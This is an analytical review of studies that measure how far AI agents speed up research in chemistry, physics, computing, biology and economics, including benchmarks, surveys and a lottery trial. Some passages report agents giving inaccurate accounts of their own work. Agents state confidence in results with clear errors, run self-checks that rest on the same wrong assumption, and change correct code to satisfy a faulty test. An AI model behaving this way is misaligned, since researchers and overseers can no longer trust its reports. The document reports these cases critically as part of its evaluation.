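An agent can also use a rough economic analysis to choose which experiments to run. *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* (Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues, 2026) describes CICERO, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that finds ways to extract valuable elements from industrial waste. Its planning agent considers how valuable and concentrated each element is, how critical its supply is and how pure the product is likely to be. It then picks a target, proposes a chemical method and writes instructions for a robot to run 96 experiments.

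Given wastewater from oil and gas extraction, the agent chose to recover magnesium. It noted that copper might be worth more per atom, but that magnesium was far more abundant and would be cheaper to recover. One of the first 96 experiments recovered magnesium hydroxide at 99.4% purity and 86% yield. The team got similar results with a thousand times the volume, though still only in a laboratory test.

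The experiments confirmed that the chemistry worked but did not test whether the process would be profitable. PNNL's *AI Speeds Selective and High-Yield Recovery of Critical Minerals from Industrial Waste* (2026) accurately calls the agent's economic analysis "a first assessment" and doesn't compare it with an engineer's. Making a kilogram of magnesium hydroxide this way takes at least 1.4 kilograms of sodium hydroxide, so a full analysis would have to compare the product's selling price with the cost of the sodium hydroxide.

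A first assessment may be enough for choosing experiments. If the agent picks a poor target, the laboratory loses a few days. Rejecting a good target is a worse error, as is excluding a relevant paper when an agent screens papers for a systematic review. CICERO does not yet reconsider its choice of target after seeing the results, though Ritchhart and colleagues expect to add this.

PNNL says that CICERO reduced the work from months or years to days. The work on one of the study's two magnet wastes took about three days. No team did the same work by hand for comparison. People still moved samples between machines, corrected the maximum concentration of one chemical, fixed small problems in the robot's instructions and set the agent's purity target. The time saving may well be large, but most of it comes from automating experiments, so it is weak evidence of how much faster an agent can do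 a techno-economic analysis.

### An ammonia plant from brief to price

Schweidtmann's ChemE-as-Code is the most complete published example. It stores every part of a plant's design in linked text files, so that agents can edit them and programs can check them for consistency. The agents choose and connect the calculations, but ordinary engineering software produces the numbers. In October 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used ChemE-as-Code to design a plant near Rotterdam that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas.

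The agents produced a converged simulation, equipment lists, a layout, a safety study, a capital cost estimate and a techno-economic analysis. The main engineering stage took about 27 hours and 60 agent sessions. The design sessions cost $224 in model fees, excluding the session that coordinated the others. Schweidtmann wrote the brief, set the budget and settled questions the agents referred back, but does not report how many hours this took, so the study gives no speed-up for the task. Schweidtmann says the study is not evidence that the agents are more productive than an engineering team.

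The analysis put the cost of the ammonia at €688 a tonne, compared with an assumed €439 for imports, so the plant would not be competitive. This conclusion is more reliable than the €688 estimate itself. The plant uses about 28 gigajoules of gas per tonne of ammonia, so gas would have to be roughly €9 per gigajoule cheaper to close the gap if nothing else changed. However, the import price excluded shipping, which would narrow the gap. If the gap had been only €30, an ordinary error in the capital cost could have reversed the conclusion.

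No independent engineer has reviewed the design. Its energy use and carbon dioxide emissions were within or close to published ranges for ammonia plants, which is some evidence that the balances are reasonable. For several reactors and separators, the agents specified conversion rates instead of calculating them from the chemistry, and they wrote their own simplified models of the furnace and steam system. Ammonia production is also one of the best-documented processes in chemical engineering, so an agent working on a new process would have much less to copy and would have to guess more of the data.

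Schweidtmann also tested whether the automatic checks could find mistakes. They caught all 19 faults that were written with knowledge of the rules, but only 4 of 12 that a separate agent wrote without seeing the rules. They also missed all four implausible values that were consistent with the rest of the files, including a pressure that was wrong by a factor of ten. Other agents reviewed the design and found real engineering defects, but they used the same model as the designers and might miss the same errors.

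In the most revealing test of cost analysis, an agent was asked to increase the plant's capacity by 20%. It updated the simulation, the cost estimate and many other files in 49 minutes for $8.55, and the checks found no errors. But it had not made the equipment or pipes any larger, so its estimate was for a higher output from the old plant. The agent reported the problem and said it would not trust its own costs. Its budget was tight, and it might have done better with a larger one.

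The same mistake in the example plant would raise output to 60,000 tonnes and running costs to $24 million but leave the capital cost at $100 million. The break-even price would appear to be $596 a tonne. Under the 0.6 rule the larger plant would cost about $112 million, and the correct price would be $618. An engineer who looked only at the final spreadsheet could easily miss the error.

### The comparison that is missing

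Health economists have come closer to a proper test of accuracy. In *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, Amdahl and Grindley used their company's AI tool to rebuild seven models of whether medical treatments are worth their cost. Three were published models and four were examples made for the test. The rebuilt models' estimates of total costs differed from the originals by 0.6% on average and 5.9% at most. Their estimates of net benefit (the value of the health gained minus the cost) differed by 2.0% on average and 19.0% at most.

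Net benefit is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in costs can cause a large error in net benefit. Likewise, if the example plant sells its product for $680 a tonne, a 1% error in the $635 break-even price changes the profit margin by 14%. Amdahl and Grindley also gave the tool the information it needed to rebuild each model, so their test shows that it could do the calculations, but not whether it would have chosen sensible assumptions.

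*An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling* (Mukashov, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with human experts on questions about national economies. Independent senior economists graded the answers, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The agent cut the work from weeks to minutes, but it used an economic model that people had already built, and building the model is much of the work when analyzing a new chemical plant.

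A good test of agents on techno-economic analysis would combine these two approaches. Researchers could choose 40 analyses with complete data, covering several technologies and published after the AI model's training ended, so that the answers could not be in its training data. Engineers would receive only the original brief, and would do a randomly chosen half of the analyses with an agent and the rest with their usual software alone. The researchers would count all human hours, and reviewers would judge the results without knowing which ones were produced with the agent.

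The reviewers would need to compare yields, capital costs and running costs as well as the final price, since errors can cancel out. An agent could underestimate the example plant's capital cost at $100 million instead of $130 million, overestimate its running costs at $20 million instead of $16.5 million, and still get the price almost exactly right. Several engineers should also repeat some of the analyses independently. If their prices typically differed by 25%, an agent that came within 20% of the published figure would be doing about as well as another engineer. The test should include a few plants that companies have since built, because published estimates can also be wrong.

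Such a test would be expensive, but much cheaper than building the wrong plant. Schweidtmann says controlled comparisons with engineers are being prepared for process design and other tasks.

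## Calculation, data analysis and laboratory work

Researchers keep more of the time an agent saves when its work is easy to check, as with a numerical answer in physics or a faster version of an old program. Ideas about how a disease works are hard to check because they need experiments, which agents can plan quickly but often can't shorten. The cost estimate for a new chemical plant is also much harder to check than a numerical answer, since nobody can fully check it until a company builds the plant.

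### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from areas such as quantum field theory, cosmology and fluid flow. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, solved 49 at an average cost of $2.33. Without AI, a world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less, but physicists in neighbouring specialties would take much longer.

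In one problem, the agent had to calculate the Page time of a model black hole, roughly when information starts to come back out of it. This required finding a paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four dimensions and writing a program to solve them. A co-author of that paper took about a day by adapting the original calculations. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have taken several days.

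These are called "turn-the-crank" problems because solving them means extending a known result with known techniques. The experts who supplied the problems were advised to publish any important results rather than submit them. The test therefore measures how well agents do the routine calculations of current research, and contains no major open problems.

Astra's solutions were easy to check because the experts had also supplied answers, but several of those answers were wrong. Chandra and colleagues initially marked Astra's solutions to these problems as incorrect, then found subtle errors in the experts' work.

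A physicist doing new research has no known answer to compare with, and repeating the calculation by hand would use up all the time saved. A faster check is to ask a second agent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems, all of which Astra also solved. If a physicist had accepted every answer on which the two agreed and worked out the other four by hand, at eight hours each, the manual work would have averaged 0.64 hours per problem. With another half hour to write each question, the task speed-up would be 8/1.14, or about 7, and the two agents would cost about $7 per problem. This assumes that the agents gave different answers to the one problem they both got wrong.

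Agreement between models can also be misleading. On the Page time problem, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used formulas from the earlier paper that are valid only in five dimensions. A careful physicist would also test an answer on a simpler case with a known solution, and the time this takes would reduce the speed-up somewhat.

Each agent tried the full set only once, so the scores are uncertain. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate between about 89% and almost 100%. Without web search, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly rejected two of the others as impossible.

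### From a calculation to a project

A physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after someone has asked a good question and turned it into something that can be calculated. If the calculation is too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are not good at changing direction like this, and the new problems they propose are often about uninteresting details.

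*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a test of whole projects, supports this impression. Its 56 tasks are based on research that 42 physicists had done themselves. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent receives a brief like the one a professor might give at the start of a project, then has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it has to get the right numbers and meet every requirement that the physicist considered essential to the work's scientific validity.

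Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts (27%), with three attempts at each task. Astra passed 23%, although it had solved 98% of Chandra and colleagues' calculations. Opus got the numbers right in 77 attempts, but 31 of those failed an essential requirement and would have been accepted if only the numbers had been checked.

If a physicist had to redo every failed project from the beginning, Opus would make the work at most 1.4 times faster, even if giving instructions and checking the results took no time. The real figure could be higher, because a failed attempt may contain usable work. Trying again also helps, since on 45% of the tasks at least one of Opus's three attempts succeeded. But the physicist would have to recognise which attempt had succeeded.

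The AI reviewer that judged the papers also made mistakes. Physicists checked all 168 attempts by one version of Astra and found nine that should have passed. Correcting these raised that version's pass rate from 15% to 20%.

The physicists also recorded why Astra failed, sometimes giving more than one reason. They found poor reasoning in 48% of the 143 failed attempts and poor physical intuition in 34%, while mistakes in the physics itself were less common. In a typical reasoning error, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Such a check will always pass, so a person can't rely on an agent's report that it has verified its own work.

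### Faster programs with the same output

When scientists replace an old program with a faster one, they can check the new program's output against the old one's. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight projects that used coding agents to improve research software, mostly for genetics. One project produced RustQC, which replaces 15 tools that check the quality of RNA sequencing data. On a large dataset, RustQC cut the total running time from 15 hours and 34 minutes to just under 15 minutes, with equivalent numerical results.

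That is a speed-up of more than 60 times, but only in computing time. The 15 hours is the total for running all the old tools one after another, so a laboratory that ran several at once would have waited less. Other gains were smaller. An agent made HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing, 31% faster with almost no human help after the first prompt. The new version's output was byte-for-byte identical to the old one's.

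The other seven projects needed much more checking. In one, an agent rewrote STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of RNA to places in a genome. To get beyond 90% agreement with the original, the scientists had to trace individual fragments through both programs. Agreement eventually reached 99.8% in a test on yeast. In another project, agents added new statistical methods to a package called bayesm. The first results looked plausible but were wrong, and only further tests exposed the defects.

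In one project, a faulty test raised a false alarm, and the agent responded by changing correct code. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the eight projects, reports that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors, and that the last part of a project often took the most work.

The scientists believed that agents had saved them time, and they may well be right, since some took on rewrites that a small team could hardly have attempted before. But Li and colleagues collected these accounts after the projects had begun or finished, and their assessments of time saved rely largely on the scientists' impressions, so the projects can't provide a measured speed-up for any task.

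A larger sample comes from economics, where many journals require authors to publish a replication package containing an article's data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 of these packages from five leading journals. In 496 articles, or about 11%, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Some of the gains came from better programming and others from better mathematics, such as an exact formula in place of an approximation. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

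These gains are also in computing time, so they matter most for calculations that an economist has to repeat. If a calculation takes one minute instead of ten, running it 1,000 times to see how much the result depends on the assumptions takes about 17 hours instead of a week, so an economist might run a test that would otherwise seem too slow.

The same workflow can create a lot of work for people. It flagged differences between the recalculated and published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices. An economist who spent half an hour on one difference in each would need 1,730 hours, or most of a working year. The workflow also found that removing a single unit, such as one person or one region, changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of the 1,908 articles tested. An estimate close to zero can change that much without affecting the article's conclusion, so somebody who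 understands the article has to decide which cases matter.

### Code that runs but gives wrong numbers

*AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank article by Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), cites a test in which agents wrote code for statistical analyses in economics. Letting the agents run and revise their code raised the share of correct results from 79% to 97%. In all the remaining failures, the code ran normally but returned wrong numbers, and a new analysis has no earlier output to check them against.

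If a research project had 20 such tasks, each with an independent 3% chance of producing a wrong number with no error message, the chance of at least one such error would be 46%. A common cause of these silent errors is joining two tables by an identifier that is not unique, which may attach one household's income to another household's survey answers.

People make these mistakes too. Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. It found substantive coding errors in 26 of them, even though 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible. Rerunning the code would reproduce many such errors exactly.

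The World Bank team used to organise quarterly reviews in which about 15 people checked one another's code. It has now turned its checklists into instructions for an agent, which reads the code and lists possible errors by severity. The researcher decides which ones the agent may fix and still makes choices such as whom to include in the sample. Code can be reviewed as soon as it is ready, but how much checking time this saves depends on how many errors the agent misses. The agent found all three errors that the team had planted in a small test package. Real projects are much larger, and because the agent reads only the code and documentation, it can't check the data for duplicate identifiers.

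### Leads from 74 mouse brains

PerturbAI, a biotechnology company in San Francisco, disabled 1,947 disease-associated genes in the brains of mice to see how this affected the activity of other genes. The resulting atlas covers more than 7.7 million cells (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026, *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*). The cells came from 74 mice (Orelli, 2026, *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*).

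OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research then had 1,946 agents compare the results with published studies and suggest explanations. The agents finished in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). In one lead, disrupting the gene Dctn1 increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol, which suggested a possible link between cholesterol transport and the death of brain cells.

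OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* suggests that scientists could find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months". The researchers estimated that one person would need months to a year by assuming how long it takes to review each gene and paper in turn, but nobody timed people doing the same work. A biologist working alone would probably have examined only a few promising genes, so much of the time supposedly saved is for work that nobody would have done by hand.

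Experts evaluated some of the results by comparing 20 pairs of reports. Each pair had one report from the large group of agents and one from a single agent, and the experts didn't know which was which. They preferred the large group's report in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with 5 ties. *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that they considered the reports' novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up work and confidence.

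These ratings are reasonable evidence that a group of agents wrote better reports than a single agent. They don't show that the agents did better than a biologist, because AI wrote both reports in each pair. They also don't show that the explanations are true. In the largest workload, the group cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, and a report with that many more sources may look more convincing even if its explanation is wrong.

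The Dctn1 lead shows why an experiment is still necessary. The extra cholesterol production might damage brain cells, but it might also be the cells' response to damage or a harmless side effect. A biologist could block the increase and see whether the cells survive longer. Until someone does this, the lead is only a reason to investigate cholesterol.

A laboratory with more leads may not make more discoveries. Suppose it can test ten leads a year, and one in ten turns out to be right. It will make about one discovery a year whether it has 50 leads or 1,000. If agents helped it choose better, so that three in ten were right, it would make three. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of the agents' leads that are confirmed by testing, compared with the share for leads that biologists chose without agents.

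### Planning time and laboratory time

The 32 minutes began after PerturbAI had the atlas, which took months to make, according to 凤凰网科技. Suppose a smaller experiment on cells takes ten weeks: two for planning (40 hours of the researcher's work), six for growing and measuring the cells (60 hours), and two for analysis (60 hours). An agent makes the planning and analysis ten times faster, after counting the time spent checking its work. In the last row of the table, a robot also takes over two-thirds of the laboratory work.

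| | Researcher's hours | Weeks until the result |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 160 | 10 |
| Agent for planning and analysis | 70 | 6.4 |
| Agent and robot | 30 | 6.4 |

The researcher's work becomes 5.3 times faster with the agent and robot, but the result arrives only 1.6 times sooner. A faster agent could save at most another three days. The robot could still produce more results by running many experiments at once, as CICERO did with batches of 96 in a search for ways to recover metals from waste.

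OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) describes how Beatriz Yankelevich, a graduate student at MIT, connected a language model to the laboratory software that controls measurements on quantum chips. Preparing and running experiments on these chips can take months and require hundreds or thousands of preliminary measurements. The model runs and refines the routine ones, which leaves Yankelevich more time to design experiments and analyse data. This can save many hours of human work even if every measurement takes as long as before.

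An agent can usually shorten laboratory work only by reaching the answer with fewer experiments. If a chemist needs ten rounds of experiments to find a good catalyst, and each round takes one day of planning and three days of reactions, the search takes 40 days. An agent that planned instantly would cut this to 30 days, and one that also chose the experiments well enough to finish in six rounds would cut it to 18.

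Choosing well requires the kind of judgement that You and colleagues found some agents lacked in their physics projects. Some could not tell which source of error mattered most in an experiment, and others kept adjusting the wrong setting when something went wrong. On a computer, such a mistake wastes some computing time, but in a laboratory it can waste days of instrument time and a batch of samples.

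## What surveys and usage records say about hours saved

The time scientists save overall depends on how much of the week they spend on tasks that AI speeds up. Measuring that share requires surveying scientists or examining what they use AI for. Three AI companies did both in autumn 2026.

Codreanu and colleagues carried out Google's study with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fifteen of the study's 18 authors have positions at Google or Google DeepMind. Liao and both co-authors work for OpenAI, though two of the three also have university posts. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) is the full report of the study that the company also published as *How scientists use Claude*.

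| | Codreanu and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Google and Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Usage records | 15 million Gemini interactions | 580,186 messages from 1,819 academic scientists | 207,049 research sessions |
| People surveyed | 637 | 251 | 528 |
| Main result on time | Scientists report saving nearly 7 hours a week | Scientists estimate that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI | Use of Claude for each activity, compared with the time researchers spend on it |

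None of the studies timed scientists working with and without AI. Their results are only partly about research agents, because the studies also cover ordinary chatbots.

### Nearly seven hours a week

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a Google survey in which scientists in the United States and Britain reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week, or 14% of a 50-hour week. Work that used to take 50 hours would then take 43, so a scientist could do about 1.16 times as much in the same time (50/43). The ratio would be 1.21 for a 40-hour week and 1.13 for a 60-hour week.

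For the week's work as a whole, 1.16 is an upper limit, because it assumes that the scientist works through all seven saved hours and uses them as well as the other 43. Respondents said they put most of the saved time back into research, but seven hours made up of ten-minute savings may be less useful than a free day. If scientists used only half the saved time for work, the ratio would fall to 1.08.

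Research alone could grow by more than this, because scientists also teach, referee papers and sit on committees. Suppose research takes up 25 of the 50 hours. If AI saved seven hours of administration and the scientist spent them all on research, research time would rise to 32 hours, a factor of 1.28. If AI instead saved the seven hours on research, the same work would take 18 hours, and the scientist could do 1.39 times as much in the original 25. Even these favourable cases are far below the speed-ups that companies advertise for single tasks.

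The ratio also depends on whether the seven hours already exclude time spent checking AI's output. Mihai Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) treats this checking time as a deduction from the gains, but scientists may already subtract it when they estimate how many hours AI saves them.

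If nobody had already subtracted checking time, Codreanu's percentages would give a minimum correction. This minimum assumes that everyone saves the same number of hours, and that 11% of people spend none of them on checking, 43% spend a tenth and 46% spend a quarter. Checking would then take up about 16% of the time saved, or 1.1 hours, leaving at most 5.9 hours and a ratio of 1.13. If the last group instead spent half of their saved time on checking, about 5.1 hours would remain and the ratio would be 1.11.

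A better survey question would let people report time lost as well as time saved. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a company that asked its employees whether an AI tool had saved or lost them time that week, and how many hours. The company also asked how much time they had spent dealing with colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. The second question matters in science too, since a scientist who saves an hour on a careless draft may add two hours to a co-author's work.

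### Twice as fast, on part of the week

OpenAI asked scientists about speed rather than hours saved. On average across eight research activities, they thought they would need 1.9 times as many hours to do the same amount of work equally well without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The estimates were highest for writing research software (2.83 times) and lowest for research administration (1.35 times), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

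A speed-up of 1.9 over a whole 50-hour week would save almost 24 hours, more than three times what Google's respondents reported. Both figures could be right if AI helps with only part of the week. If it makes 15 hours of weekly work 1.9 times as fast, it saves about seven hours. Coverage, the share of research time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, would then limit any further gain. Even if AI cut those 15 hours to zero, the other 35 would take as long as before, so a scientist could do only 50/35, or 1.43, times as much work.

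Asking about equal quality is better than asking only about time, because scientists should then count the hours needed to bring AI's output up to standard. But the answers still depend on how well people judge their own speed, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial judged theirs badly. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the scientists' estimates for the same reason and thinks AI enthusiasts are especially bad at judging their own productivity, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

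When OpenAI asked the same scientists about difficulties with its programme, 45.4% named the time they spend checking and correcting output, more than named any other problem. The message records show that, on average, scientists followed up 31.8% of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. 智东西 gives the rate as 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater scientific expertise.

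This follow-up rate is a poor measure of time spent checking. It counts a request only if the next message about a scientific task in the same conversation, within seven days, asks for clarification, checking or revision. It misses scientists who open a cited paper, test the code on old data or ask a colleague, but includes those who ask ChatGPT to shorten a good paragraph. The 31.8% rate could therefore understate or overstate the burden of checking.

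Requests for autonomous research from start to finish made up only 0.4% of the average scientist's messages, though one request to an agent can replace many ordinary messages. The 1.9 figure is therefore mostly an estimate of how much AI helps with tasks that scientists still direct. It could understate how much time agents will save once scientists delegate more.

### What scientists use AI for

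Usage records don't rely on memory, but they count messages or sessions rather than hours saved. A researcher can save a day of work with one short exchange or waste a day on a hundred messages.

The three companies' records differ on what scientists use AI for most. In OpenAI's study, 27.7% of the average scientist's messages were for reading and learning, and 26.9% were for writing and communication. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that 42% of interactions in Google's data were for data analysis and modelling, and 14% were for communicating research. Claude's users divided their sessions almost equally between data analysis and writing.

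Some of this probably reflects real differences between the products and their users, and some comes from how each company counts. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* also cites OpenAI figures from June and July that separate ChatGPT from Codex. In those figures, reading accounted for more than 35% of ChatGPT requests and writing for more than 30%. To identify scientists' conversations, Google removed non-work and educational ones, kept those from occupations where research is common, and then used a classifier to find the scientific work among them.

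Anthropic's study is the most informative about coverage, because it compares use with the time researchers spend on each activity. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, and 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary, give these figures:

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
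| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Relative to the time they spend on it, researchers use Claude least for work that often requires a laboratory or patients. Developing ideas and hypotheses takes up 7.1% of research time but only 2.1% of Claude Code sessions. Yet when Anthropic asked 528 researchers which activities mattered most, they ranked ideas first and data gathering second. Ideas made up about 8% of Claude Science sessions, so part of the gap may depend on which tool researchers use.

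The shares of research time exclude teaching, refereeing and other duties, which take up 63.4% of researchers' working time, according to Anthropic's source. Data analysis therefore takes up about 10% of an average researcher's whole week, so even an agent that made it instantaneous would save about four hours out of 40. The figure of eleven hours applies only to someone who spends all 40 hours on research.

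These shares are estimates from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that its creators built with a language model and checked against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. Individual researchers also differ widely from the average. A bioinformatician may analyse data all week, while a field biologist may do so for two months a year.

#### How often the classifier is wrong

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's researchers used a language model to classify the sessions instead of reading them. The model decided whether each session was scientific research, then assigned it to a field, a subfield and one of the SciNet tasks. 박 reports that Anthropic tested this classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. It got the field right 83% of the time, the subfield 74% and the task 69%. Half of the transcripts contained the wording of the label, which made them easier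 to classify. On the other half, the classifier got the task right 64% of the time.

An error rate of about one in three makes figures for single tasks unreliable, including the finding that drafting manuscripts accounts for 18.6% of Claude sessions. It affects totals for broad activities less, because a session that the classifier labels as "cleaning data" when the researcher was running a statistical test still counts as data analysis. Anthropic also repeated its analysis using only the 60–62% of sessions classified with the most confidence, and the main correlations changed by no more than 0.04.

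That check offers limited reassurance, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. Real sessions are also probably messier than artificial ones. A researcher may clean a dataset, plot it and write the caption in one conversation, but the classifier has to choose a single task. OpenAI's staff did not read the scientists' messages, and critics of the study told Nature that this prevented humans from verifying the labels.

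Anthropic's sample included only individual subscriptions, so it missed scientists who use Claude through an employer's account. It also excluded Claude Code sessions that a program started without a person taking part, which is how a laboratory might run hundreds of agents at once. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. The Claude Code figures therefore describe an unusual group of researchers and probably miss some of the most automated work.

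### What scientists expect

The most quoted result of OpenAI's study is that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated when it would happen with AI. EconoTimes reports that 97.6% of the 250 who answered expected it sooner. This includes anyone who expected to gain only a few months, so the more useful figures are the 72% who expected to gain at least three years and the 21.6% who expected to gain at least seven.

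In mathematics and statistics, 31% of respondents thought AI would cut the ten years to three or fewer, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. The fields with the highest expectations are also those where results are easiest to check, so respondents may have taken ease of checking into account.

OpenAI also asked for reasons and found 367 in the written answers. Just over half (52%) were about finishing research tasks faster, while 23% were about finding more promising questions and 14% about exploring a wider range of them. Most of the optimism therefore rests on the assumption that faster tasks lead to faster discovery, so citing the 98% as evidence for that assumption is circular.

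When respondents were asked to choose up to three limits on their research, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% a lack of funding and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. AI can help directly with the lack of time or staff, but not with the lack of funding.

In an Anthropic survey reported by 新智元, 38% of researchers thought AI already matched top researchers at data analysis, and 94% thought it would by 2030. They were more divided about whether AI would complete a whole project independently, with 40% expecting this by 2030 and 64% by 2035.

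### Earlier surveys

A few months earlier, far fewer researchers were using agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Although 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent such as Claude Code more than once a week. The rate was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. The question covered only command-line agents, so it missed people who used agents solely through desktop programs.

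The respondents were more hopeful about their own work than about their field. On a ten-point scale, 88% scored AI's effect on writing publishable papers above 5, but 70% scored its effect on social science as a whole lower than its effect on productivity. Anthropic suggests that they may fear more papers competing for the same attention. OpenAI's 98% figure came from other fields and a different question, so both results may be right.

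Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* reports that in an earlier set of interviews, 91% of scientists wanted more AI in their research and 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier to using it. These figures are harder to weigh because the guide promotes a product designed to solve that problem. The concern is still credible, since it fits the complaints about checking in OpenAI's survey.

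### Who answers and who pays

People who like AI are more likely to take part in studies of it. Google recruited its respondents through online panels, which Hall notes may contain too many frequent AI users, and 77% of the respondents used AI frequently or intensively. OpenAI's respondents had applied for free access to ChatGPT and then chosen to answer a survey about AI. The social scientists in Anthropic's earlier survey had responded to an invitation that offered access to Claude, though they resembled a previous sample recruited with a more general invitation.

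A survey that overrepresents frequent users could overstate the average time saved. Suppose the frequent users in Google's survey save 8.5 hours a week and everyone else saves two. Since 77% of respondents are frequent users, the average is seven hours. If only half of all scientists were frequent users, the true average would be about 5.3 hours, and the ratio for a 50-hour week would be 1.12 instead of 1.16. Surveying ten times as many people from the same panels would not correct this error.

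The companies' commercial interest could also bias the results, since they chose the questions and decided which findings to headline. OpenAI published the summary of its study on the day it announced, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, that it would expand free access to as many as 200,000 researchers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions.

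Bias of this kind is most likely in the estimates of hours and speed-ups, which depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers them. It is less likely in the message counts, because scientists sent those messages to get their work done. A company's enthusiasm could affect how it classifies the messages, but not how many were sent. A wish to sell AI also doesn't explain why Google published figures on checking time, or why Anthropic reported that researchers make little use of Claude for the activities they value most.

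Outsiders can't settle these doubts by redoing the analysis, because the companies share only aggregate results, as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI points out in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*. The institute has released its own records. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) describe more than 200,000 queries to two of its research tools, with logs of what users did next. The logs include clicks on citations, so anyone can count how often users open the papers behind an answer, which is one direct measure of how often they check it. The records don't measure how many hours the tools saved.

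OpenAI's programme offered an unusually good opportunity to measure how free access to ChatGPT affects researchers' time. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the first wave drew more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 researchers, and that OpenAI planned to award the first 10,000 places by a lottery among eligible applicants. The lottery's winners and losers should be equally enthusiastic about AI, so comparing time diaries kept by both groups for a few weeks would have measured the effect of free access, though some of the losers would have paid for ChatGPT or used a rival. OpenAI is awarding places in the next round first come, first served, so the keenest applicants are likely to get them.

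## Whether researchers finish more research

Giving out AI subscriptions by lottery can show whether researchers finish more work, as well as whether they save time. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran such a lottery among social scientists in 2026 and found no clear increase in papers. Publication records suggest much larger gains, but they are harder to interpret because those scientists chose whether to use AI.

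### A lottery among 960 social scientists

The trial began in March 2026 with 1,208 quantitative social scientists at universities in the United States and Canada. In its recruitment notice, MIT invited everyone from third-year doctoral students to full professors and offered half the participants two months of Claude Code. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* [Researchers given Claude Code had 14% more projects, but no clear difference in paper outcomes], describes the design and results in detail.

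Of the 1,208 participants, 248 already used coding agents, so the team followed them separately. It randomly assigned the other 960 by department, with 400 people in the Claude Code group and 560 in the control group. Keeping departments together made people in the control group less likely to pick up the tool from a colleague. The Claude Code group received a tutorial and a two-month Claude Max subscription, which includes Claude Code and would have cost about $200. The team also registered its outcome measures in advance, which kept it from choosing the most favorable one afterwards. After six months, 82% of the Claude Code group and 79% of the control group answered the final survey.

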